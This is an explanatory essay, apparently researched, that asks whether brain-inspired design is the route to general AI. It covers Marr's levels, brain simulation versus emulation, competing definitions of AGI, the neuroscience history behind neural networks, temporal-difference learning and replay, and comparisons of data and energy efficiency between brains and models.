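# Brain-inspired architectures as a route to artificial general intelligence, and the limits of fruit-fly brain simulation

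## What brain-inspired AI, brain simulation and general intelligence mean

In brain-inspired artificial intelligence (AI), designers base a system's learning rules, architecture or goals on what neuroscientists know about brains. Some researchers think this is the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. They also think AI research went wrong by ignoring how brains work. Others reply that engineers can build general intelligence without a brain-like design. The fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, is part of this dispute because it is one of the few animals whose whole brain neuroscientists have mapped connection by connection, and because sceptics ask how human-level AI could be near when nobody can yet simulate a fly.

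### Neurons, real and artificial

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage crosses a threshold, a typical neuron fires a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, junctions where the spike releases chemicals that excite or inhibit the next neuron. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how animals learn. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and the fruit fly's at about 140,000.

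An artificial neural network is a greatly simplified version of a biological one. Each unit receives numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to get its output. The weights correspond to synaptic strengths. In an ordinary artificial network, a unit's output is a single number, without spikes or timing.

Engineers set the weights by training. A program runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are as a single number, the loss L, and calculates how L would change if each weight w changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. This process is called gradient descent, and training a large network means repeating it many times. Programs usually calculate the derivatives ∂L/∂w by backpropagation, which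 works backwards through the network from its output. Whether brains do anything similar has long been disputed.

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2017. It processes text as a sequence of word fragments. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how relevant the other fragments are to each fragment and mixes in information from them in that proportion. After many layers, a language model gives a probability for every possible next fragment. Critics who say that present AI lacks something mostly have transformers of this kind in mind.

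### What there is to copy

People who want to build AI "like the brain" may have different projects in mind. Some want to find out which algorithms the brain uses and implement them in ordinary software. Others build neuromorphic hardware, chips whose circuits compute with spikes. Still others want to copy a particular brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, which proponents call whole brain emulation.

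The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) offered a good way to tell these apart. He argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level describes what the device computes and why. A cash register adds up prices, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. These rules define addition regardless of which machine carries it out.

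The middle level is the choice of representation and algorithm. The register might use Arabic numerals, add from the rightmost digit and carry; binary or Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

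Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis, not of organisation, so they do not rank parts by size. One can ask all of Marr's questions about a single neuron or a whole brain. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each, though he granted that some algorithms suit some materials better. A brain has around ten thousand times as many connections as cells, because nerve fibres take few resources and grow in three dimensions. Conventional circuits have mostly flat wiring and often run the same operations better in sequence.

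Researchers who borrow algorithms copy the middle level, and perhaps the top one, but discard the bottom one. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, an online essay, takes this position. Its main example is the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of some thirty neurons that produces a rhythm. Decades of work have not fully explained how the cluster does this, but a programmer can produce a rhythm in one line of code. The essay counts an algorithm the brain uses as brain-inspired even if engineers reinvent it without looking at a brain. That definition is generous, because their success would be good evidence for the method but poor evidence that anyone needed neuroscience to find it.

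Neuromorphic engineers copy part of the bottom level. Spiking chips don't have to run brain-inspired algorithms, which can also run on ordinary processors. The usual argument for spiking chips is that they use less energy. One reader of the essay objected that robots with human-level intelligence, running on computers the size of a human brain, would eventually need such chips. The essay's author answered that a computer could be about 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a human brain before its electricity cost as much as the local minimum wage.

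Emulation also starts at the bottom, but its proponents hope to reproduce the upper levels without having to work them out separately. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning one particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. This would take a database of the brain's parts and knowledge of the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If both are good enough, the model will reproduce the brain's algorithms even if nobody understands them. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers would still need some functional understanding, if only to recognise which data matter and to test the result. Emulation is compatible with the view of Marr, who compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because Marr wanted to explain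 the brain, and someone can reproduce a thing without being able to explain it.

### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sharply distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", terms people often use interchangeably. The report defines a simulation as a system that gives the same outputs as the target system from the same inputs and starting conditions, but may work entirely differently inside. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

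Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different inner workings would fit the same text.

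Sandberg and Bostrom, from whom the distinction comes, also give a strict version of it. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f under input I, and produces output O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition is hard to apply to brains because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the copy no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the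 original might equally well have done.

The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" is hard to apply to a brain. A programmer who emulates an old computer on a new one reproduces what the processor does to the bits in memory and ignores the currents in the old circuits. This works because the logic does not depend on the finer electrical details, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Brain emulation requires that the brain also have a level below which details can be ignored. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to their report, most participants placed that level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters within each part of a cell. That range is wide, and it reflects opinion rather than measurement. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter as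 an unresolved question.

They do propose a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", and describe models along seven dimensions: accuracy of the wiring, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, changes in connections over time, realism of each neuron, chemical modulation and time resolution. A model that exceeds this standard is only a candidate, and researchers still have to measure how faithfully it matches the real brain.

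They call a model "whole-brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. This count is useful, but a model can include every neuron and still not be an emulation if it represents each one crudely. Fly simulation is in roughly this position today, since a network with the fly's wiring already runs on ordinary hardware but no faithful emulation of the animal exists.

Even these writers do not use "simulation" consistently. In the essay on building brains, Schons, a co-author of the report, says that large language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. In the diary example, however, a language model does count as a simulation. The two statements are compatible if the first is about modelling tissue and the second is about imitating what a person writes. Headlines about a "simulated brain" seldom make clear which kind of simulation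 is involved.

### Human-level AI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) says that the term's meaning has shifted since the time when only technical papers used it.

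The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

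A much weaker one appears in the early wording of a question on a forecasting website, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. There a single unified system has to do the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to interpret;
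- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person could do all of this easily. The site has since retitled Anthony's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which now includes the qualifier "weakly".

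Under the Metaculus definition, a system could be hopeless at auditing a large company's accounts and still count as AGI. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's, a system that can't do most of an auditor's work better than about nine in ten auditors doesn't count, whatever else it can do. The Metaculus definition is weaker in this respect but stricter in another, because a system that outperformed people in every profession could still fail it by doing badly at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

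Neither modern definition requires a system to resemble a brain. A 1997 definition quoted by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, comes closer. Under that definition, AGI would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". But the two modern definitions are entirely at Marr's top level, which concerns only what the machine can do. So anyone who believes that present AI lacks something essential to general intelligence, in either of these senses, should be able to name work it cannot do as a result.

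### The argument for the brain-inspired route

The case for letting neuroscience lead the way to AGI comes in many versions. Most of them fit this pattern:

1. Earlier AI research ignored the brain.
2. Present AI therefore lacks something that general intelligence needs.
3. Neuroscience can supply what is missing.
4. So brain-inspired design is the right route to general intelligence.

Premise 2 does not necessarily follow from premise 1. Even if AI researchers ignored the brain, they might have found the necessary ingredients by trial and error, or found substitutes, as aircraft designers did when they used jet engines and metal frames in place of muscles and feathers (Schons's comparison). Premise 2 could also be true and premise 1 false, if researchers borrowed the wrong things from the brain. So we cannot tell from this history what today's systems lack.

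Premise 3 can be false even if something is missing, because neuroscientists may not have discovered it either, or may know it only as a mass of detail that engineers cannot use. How plausible the premise is also depends on the project. Some researchers expect neuroscience to supply a better learning algorithm, while others expect the benefit to come from spikes, and evidence for one expectation need not support the other.

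"The right route" could mean a possible route, the fastest route or the only route. A possible route is one that would lead to general intelligence if people followed it far enough. This claim is fairly easy to believe, because human brains already have general intelligence, and it is compatible with any number of other routes. Defenders of the fastest-route claim have to show that a year of work on brain-inspired designs produces more progress than a year spent on the alternatives, including simply scaling up transformers. One human-level system built without help from neuroscience would refute the claim that it is the only route. The premises support at most the first reading. To support the last, premise 3 would have to be that nothing except neuroscience can supply what is missing. Writers can slide from one reading to another without noticing, because "we should learn from the brain"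 is a fair summary of all three.

Another argument is that human-level AI must be very far off because scientists cannot simulate even a fly, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Schons reports that critics of brain emulation often raise a similar objection, pointing out that nobody has a working emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The objection is relevant to brain emulation, but it applies to AI in general only if people must be able to copy a brain before they can build a machine as capable as one. That assumption is even stronger than the claim that brain-inspired design is the only route to human-level AI, since someone could borrow the brain's algorithms without copying a brain.

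*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* rejects the extra premise outright and predicts that the key principles of human intelligence will be much easier to work out than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Engineers can aim for the known abilities that make up human intelligence, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. Any given detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident, or might help the worm in some situation that comes up once in five generations, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out which. The paper presents this comparison as an intuition rather than a result.

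## Did earlier AI research ignore how brains work?

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, is probably the best-known critic to accuse AI researchers of ignoring the brain. Hawkins and Blakeslee's *On Intelligence* (2004) describes how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rejected his application for graduate study in 1981. He wanted to learn how brains work and then build machines that work the same way. Researchers in MIT's AI laboratory, as he remembers them, treated vision, language and robotics as programming problems and saw no reason to limit themselves to nature's messy solutions. He writes that some "took pride in ignoring neurobiology".

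These researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. Hawkins makes a milder complaint about the neural networks that became popular in the mid-1980s. He grants that their design was based "very loosely" on real nervous systems, but most had only three rows of units, processed static patterns and, once trained, passed information in one direction. Brains process constantly changing input and are full of feedback. Hawkins says that between the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and the thalamus beneath it, almost ten fibres run back towards the senses for every one that runs forward. He compares network researchers to people who learn that computers consist of transistors, wire three transistors into an amplifier, and start a radio industry without finding out how a computer works.

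Hawkins accuses the symbolic researchers of ignoring the brain and the network researchers of giving up on it too early. He has since written about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation (2024) excerpted, he says that brains work on "completely different principles". That may be true, but it doesn't show that researchers ignored the brain, because engineers can take an idea from the brain and build something that works very differently.

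*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) gives a very different history, in which neuroscience and AI influenced each other from the start. All four authors worked at DeepMind, the AI company Hassabis co-founded, and several of their examples are DeepMind's own systems. They also define neuroscience to include psychology, which makes their case much easier to support.

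To judge between these histories, it helps to know where each idea came from. Some inventors drew on brain research, while others worked independently and neuroscientists noticed a resemblance later. Such a resemblance can't show that AI researchers were paying attention to neuroscience.

### Neurons as logic gates

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician, developed the first artificial neuron while trying to explain the brain. In their 1943 model, a neuron fires at each time step if the number of active inputs reaches a threshold, and otherwise stays silent. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both are active, which makes it a logical AND. Lowering the threshold to one makes it an OR, and an input that blocks firing gives NOT. McCulloch and Pitts could therefore describe a network of neurons as a set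 of logical formulas.

Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, explains that McCulloch and Pitts deliberately simplified the known properties of neurons so that logical inferences and neural events would match. They also assumed that each neural pulse stood for a proposition. Piccinini doubts that anyone would defend either step today, at least in its original form.

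The historian Matthew Cobb is blunter, calling the framework "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) and saying that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". His example is a neuron that signals when a maggot's body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the maggot stretches, so its firing rate carries information that a simple on or off signal would lose.

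Physiologists already knew about firing rates when McCulloch and Pitts wrote. Pitts belonged to a Chicago group led by the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky, and Piccinini reports that Rashevsky followed mainstream physiologists in treating the frequency of impulses as the quantity that mattered. His group modelled this frequency with continuous mathematics. McCulloch and Pitts used logic instead, and so left out the firing rates that their colleagues had modelled.

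Cobb's objection is a good argument against the model as an account of the brain, but it does not show that AI's founders ignored the brain. The model was still a theory of neurons, even if a bad one. The objection also applies less to today's networks, whose units output graded numbers that one can interpret as firing rates. These units are still very crude neurons, though. According to Quanta Magazine, matching the complexity of a single biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers.

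Jerome Lettvin, a close friend of Pitts, recalled that the whole field of neurobiology ignored the theory, while the people it inspired went on to found AI. So AI researchers did borrow from a theory of the brain, but it was one that few brain researchers used.

The mathematician John von Neumann also borrowed it. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) set out the design that most digital computers still follow, and used McCulloch and Pitts's symbols to describe its circuits. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, their paper was the only one he cited in 49 pages. Von Neumann thought of the nervous system as "prima facie digital", whereas Hawkins presents the digital computer, with its central processor and intolerance of faults, as the brain's opposite. Most of what von Neumann took from neuroscience was logic that McCulloch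 and Pitts had introduced into it.

### Networks that learn and see

McCulloch and Pitts did not give their networks a practical way to learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain learns by strengthening the connections it uses. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, made public in 1958, also learned by changing its connections. His titles, listed in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, show that he meant to model the brain. He called the 1958 paper a model for information storage and organisation "in the brain", and subtitled a 1962 book *Perceptrons and the Theory of Brain Mechanisms*.

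Rosenblatt's learning rule differs from Hebb's. Suppose an input x reaches a unit through a connection of weight w, the unit's output is y, and the correct answer is t. Hebb's rule is commonly written as adding ηxy to the weight, where η is again the step size, so the connection grows whenever both ends are active. The perceptron adds η(t − y)x. If the answer is right, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If the unit should have output 1 but output 0, each active connection grows by η. Unlike Hebb's rule, the perceptron therefore needs somebody to supply the correct answers. In both, learning means changing the strength of connections, an idea that came from brain science and that AI still depends on.

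Image recognition is a better example. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle and place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small area, as though each were combining the signals of several simple cells.

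In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network, the neocognitron, by alternating layers of the two cell types. Convolutional networks, which brought about the breakthrough in image recognition in the 2010s, use the same plan. One layer slides a detector for a small pattern over the image and records how well each position matches. The next layer divides these results into neighbourhoods and often keeps only the largest in each. If the results at four neighbouring positions are 0, 9, 2 and 1, it keeps the 9. If the pattern moves slightly and the results become 0, 2, 9 and 1, it still keeps the 9, so the network can recognise an object that has shifted a little. Hassabis and colleagues trace the step of keeping the largest result directly to Hubel and Wiesel's recordings.

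Fukushima based this design on an experiment on the visual cortex, and it went on to work extremely well. Somebody might have found it without the experiment, since an object can appear anywhere in a picture and it makes sense to look for it everywhere with the same detector.

It took decades for convolutional networks to become useful. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the delay may reflect a shortage of people trained in both neuroscience and AI. Limited computing power is at least as good an explanation. Quanta Magazine reports that networks grew from three layers to dozens and then hundreds only in the 2010s, after computer scientists learned to run many of the calculations at once.

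Claims about neuroscience's smaller influences on AI are less reliable. The Transmitter traces the step of keeping the largest value to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, whereas Hassabis and colleagues trace it to complex cells. They also disagree about dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. One account traces it to synapses that fail to transmit, the other to neurons firing randomly. When two histories give different biological origins for the same technique, at least one of those origins is probably only a resemblance.

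### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error. One of its central methods, temporal-difference learning, grew out of work by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in the 1980s. A program keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from each situation s onwards. When it moves from s to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates a prediction error δ and uses it to correct the earlier estimate:

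δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α is the step size, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The program learns from the difference between one prediction and the next, so it doesn't have to wait for the final outcome.

Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Both signals start with a value of 0, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and nothing happens after the juice.

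| Trial | δ from light to tone | New value of light | δ from tone to juice | New value of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |

On the first trial, only the tone gains value. On the second, the light also gains some, because it leads to a tone that now predicts juice. After many trials, both values approach 1.

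Psychologists had long known of a similar effect in animals, called second-order conditioning. If a dog has learned that a tone means food, and a light then regularly comes before the tone, the dog will start to react to the light, even if food has never followed the light. Hassabis and colleagues say that this effect was particularly important in developing the method.

The connection with neurons came later. Wolfram Schultz recorded from neurons in monkeys' midbrains that release the chemical dopamine, and in 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the activity of these cells closely matches δ. The cells fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably predicts the juice, they respond to the signal instead of the juice. If the juice fails to arrive, their firing drops below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. The equation gives the same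 pattern. When the signal's value has reached 1, juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and missing juice produces 0 − 1 = −1.

The match between temporal-difference learning and the dopamine signal is one of the most impressive agreements between AI and neuroscience, but AI researchers got the algorithm from the psychology of learning, not from dopamine neurons. Neuroscientists sometimes lose this distinction when they list their field's contributions to AI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) opens with the claim that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience". It includes temporal-difference learning among them, while acknowledging that Sutton and Barto had "independently formalized" the dopamine signal. A few lines later, it describes every item on the list as "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding", which cannot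 be right for temporal-difference learning.

### Replay and attention

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. One of its main techniques was experience replay, in which the program stored some of its past experiences and later trained on them in random batches. Successive moments of a game are very similar, so learning from them strictly in order can make training unstable. Replay also allows the program to learn more than once from the same experience.

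Something similar seems to happen in mammals. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store an event after a single exposure. During sleep and rest, its neurons repeat patterns of activity from earlier experiences. According to one prominent theory, this repetition gradually trains the neocortex, and mixing old memories with new ones keeps the new from overwriting the old. Hassabis and colleagues say that this theory "directly inspired" experience replay, and they call DQN's store of memories "a very primitive hippocampus".

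They were in a good position to know what their colleagues had in mind. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used experience replay, under that name, in reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. DQN's designers may well have been thinking of the hippocampus when they chose it, but they could have found it in his work without drawing on neuroscience.

Attention has a more complicated history. People examine a scene one part at a time. Around 2010, researchers began to build networks that process images similarly. They take a "glimpse" of part of an image, update an internal record and choose where to look next. One of these networks learned to ignore irrelevant objects in cluttered pictures. Hassabis and colleagues say that models of primate vision inspired these networks, and the resemblance is close enough to make this believable.

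The attention mechanism in a transformer resembles the brain less closely. The network calculates several lists of numbers for each word fragment from its current representation of the text. For every pair of fragments, it measures how relevant one is to the other by multiplying a list from each, entry by entry, and adding up the products. According to The Transmitter, this is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by attention, which involves selecting information according to goals or expectations. The operation would also be hard for neurons to carry out, because it multiplies two patterns of activity together, whereas standard network models multiply activity by the strengths of connections. In 2022, Zador and colleagues used the phrase "loosely inspired", which seems about right.

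### What owed little to neurons

Symbolic AI made little use of neurons, as Hawkins complained, but its founders were interested in minds. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, recorded people thinking aloud as they solved logic problems and compared the transcripts with the steps their program took. In Marr's terms, they were looking for the mind's algorithm and leaving out its physical implementation. Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience broadly enough that even this would count, and by that definition hardly any AI research ignored the field. But Hawkins meant the brain's anatomy and physiology, and in that sense his complaint about the symbolic researchers was fair.

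Backpropagation is an application of calculus. Paul Werbos described it in 1974, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. According to Quanta Magazine, it was not directly based on neuroscience. But the people who first saw its importance for intelligence were neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, according to Hassabis and colleagues. They thought that the mind's abilities come from large numbers of simple units working in parallel, and they adopted backpropagation because they wanted a way to train brain-like networks.

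The transformer's design draws even less on the brain. Before 2017, many engineers processed language with recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in and so retain a trace of earlier words, somewhat as brains do. The transformer's designers removed this feedback. Their network processes all the words it has at once, with a numerical tag on each to mark its position. As The Transmitter points out, this avoided a serious problem in training recurrent networks, where the error signal fades or explodes as it passes back through many time steps. So one of the most important designs in current AI came partly from removing feedback, a brain-like feature and one of the things Hawkins had complained were missing.

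### Old neuroscience in new systems

Hawkins co-wrote the 2022 paper by Zador and colleagues, which calls neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. That is hard to reconcile with the view that AI ignored the brain, although Hawkins was one of 27 co-authors and may not agree with every sentence. The paper makes a narrower complaint, that neuroscience still guides AI but often through findings "that are decades old", and that exchange between the fields is much rarer than it used to be. Hassabis and colleagues give many examples of AI borrowing from neuroscience, but they also say that contact between the fields has declined.

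Ahmad (2023) makes the point more strongly in *Today's cutting-edge artificial intelligence is based on neuroscience*. He says the neuroscience in today's AI dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and that almost none of the later breakthroughs in neuroscience are evident in current systems. Ahmad runs Numenta, which Hawkins co-founded to develop brain-based AI, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

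One exception is elastic weight consolidation, a method DeepMind researchers published in 2017 to stop a network from forgetting one task while it learns another. It estimates how important each weight was for the first task and makes the important ones harder to change. Hassabis and colleagues link it to imaging studies from 2009 and 2015, in which some of a mouse's synapses grew during learning and stayed enlarged for months, apparently protecting what the animal had learned. These findings were at most eight years old when engineers used them. But elastic weight consolidation never became as central to AI as convolution or backpropagation, and refuting Zador and colleagues would take several successes on that scale.

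Borrowing from neuroscience also explains only part of AI's progress. In *AI and Neuroscience*, a shorter version of their argument, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) list new statistical methods and greater processing power among the usual explanations for recent advances, and present neuroscience as a contribution that people often overlook. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that all of AI's major leaps began in neuroscience.

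The first premise, that earlier AI research ignored the brain, is therefore false of the field as a whole, though it is roughly true of the symbolic researchers Hawkins met around 1980, who were averse to neurobiology. Today's systems rest on a few simplified ideas about neurons, most of them more than half a century old, and engineers developed these systems mainly by means other than studying the brain. This weaker claim gives much less support to the idea that something essential is missing. Engineers may have stopped borrowing from neuroscience because they lost touch with it, or because they had already taken most of what was useful to them, and the history fits either explanation.

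## The arguments for letting neuroscience guide AI

Engineers who lost touch with neuroscience may be missing something important, unless they had already taken most of what was useful from it. People who want neuroscience to guide AI believe it still has a lot to offer. They make three main arguments for this, and some also propose specific designs for engineers to copy.

### The brain as a working example

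The simplest argument is that people have general intelligence and it comes from their brains, which are physical objects. A physical system can therefore have general intelligence, and anyone who wants to build one should study the example that already works. Few AI researchers would dispute any of this except the claim that they should study the brain.

According to *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, an online essay from the era of the language model GPT-3, Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind makes the usual objection to letting neuroscience guide AI, which is that many physically possible designs might produce intelligence and evolution found only one. Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't face. Animals have to carry their brains around, and natural selection favours intelligence only where it helps them survive and reproduce.

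The essay replies that the Wright brothers did study birds, and that aircraft designers don't want to match birds, whereas many AI researchers want to match people. Its best reply is that designers could give up flapping wings because they had aerodynamics, a theory that covers both birds and aircraft. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so the essay concludes that AI researchers stopped using the brain as a guide too early. But engineers can make a lot of progress without a theory. The essay dismisses benchmarks, trial and error and scaling as "a fool's errand", yet language models have since improved enormously through those methods.

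The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives a more ambitious reply in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). He points out that an aeroplane flies faster than a bird and carries more cargo, but can't dive into water to catch a fish. He argues that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match all of them.

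This doesn't follow, because, as Marr argued, many different algorithms can usually perform the same task. The argument also looks weaker than it did in 2019, when Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the 2026 report he co-wrote, says that AI can pass medical licensing exams and write publishable prose. The transformers that do this owe little to the brain. Perhaps the remaining abilities do need a brain-like structure, but someone would have to show this for each of them. Until then, the brain's existence shows only that the brain-inspired route is possible.

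### Less data and less energy

Another argument is that brains become competent with far less data and energy than current AI. If this efficiency comes from how brains work, engineers could copy the relevant principles.

Language models train on far more language than a child hears. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an online essay from June 2026, estimates that a 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words. At about four characters per token, the word fragments that models process, that is roughly 130 million tokens. Developers train leading open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or between 115,000 and 300,000 times as much.

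Children also see, hear and touch things, and the essay estimates some of this input in bits. It assumes that each eye has a million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bits a second, and adds 20% for the second eye because the two see much the same scene. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by age 12. The essay also assumes that a token carries about 4 bits once predictable patterns are discounted.

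| What is counted | Child by age 12 | Model trained on 40 trillion tokens | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 130 million tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Model, by about 300,000 times |
| Information from the eyes or from text | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Child, by 15 times |

So the choice of unit reverses the result, and neither unit is entirely fair. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and *The data black hole at the center of AI*, another essay from June 2026, both point out that what a child sees is very repetitive and that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. On the other hand, the model's text covers law, medicine and programming, which no child learns.

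A fairer measure is how much data each needs to reach the same level of skill. *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses the popular example of driving, which a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. Even if 16 years of earlier experience are counted, the teenager has used at least 1,000 times less data than self-driving companies have. The other essay answers that a network small enough to run on a car's computer has less than a thousandth as many weights as a brain has synapses. Byrnes replied in the comments that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. This would be a good test, but nobody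 has tried it.

The energy comparison also needs a common unit, because Zador and colleagues (2026) give a total for a frontier training run, about 50 gigawatt-hours, and a rate for the brain, about 20 watts. Over 18 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours, so one training run uses as much energy as about 16,000 brains do between birth and adulthood. If the run took 100 days, its average power would be about 21 megawatts, or about that of a million brains.

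But developers train a model once and then run as many copies as they like, whereas every child has to learn separately. With enough users, the training energy per user can be lower than the energy it takes to raise one brain.

Brains seem to use energy more efficiently than conventional computers. Zador and colleagues say that only about 0.1% of neurons are active at any moment, and that synapses both store information and compute with it. Conventional computers keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. This is a good reason to study neuromorphic chips, but it doesn't show that conventional hardware can't support general intelligence. Byrnes's earlier estimate that a computer could use 10,000 times as much energy as a brain and still cost no more than the minimum wage suggests that such a system could be affordable.

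### How much of the learning did evolution do?

The strongest objection to these comparisons is that a newborn benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while an untrained network does not. Zador, who favours neuroscience as a guide, makes this point himself, arguing that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Training an artificial network has to replace both evolution and childhood learning, so comparing it with childhood learning alone is unfair.

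How much could evolution pass on? The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. Zador assumes that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. To list them, one would have to name the target of each, and picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. The full list needs

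10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador rounds this up to "at least six orders of magnitude". *Lost in translation* allows just one bit per synapse, and even then the brain needs about 17,000 times too much information.

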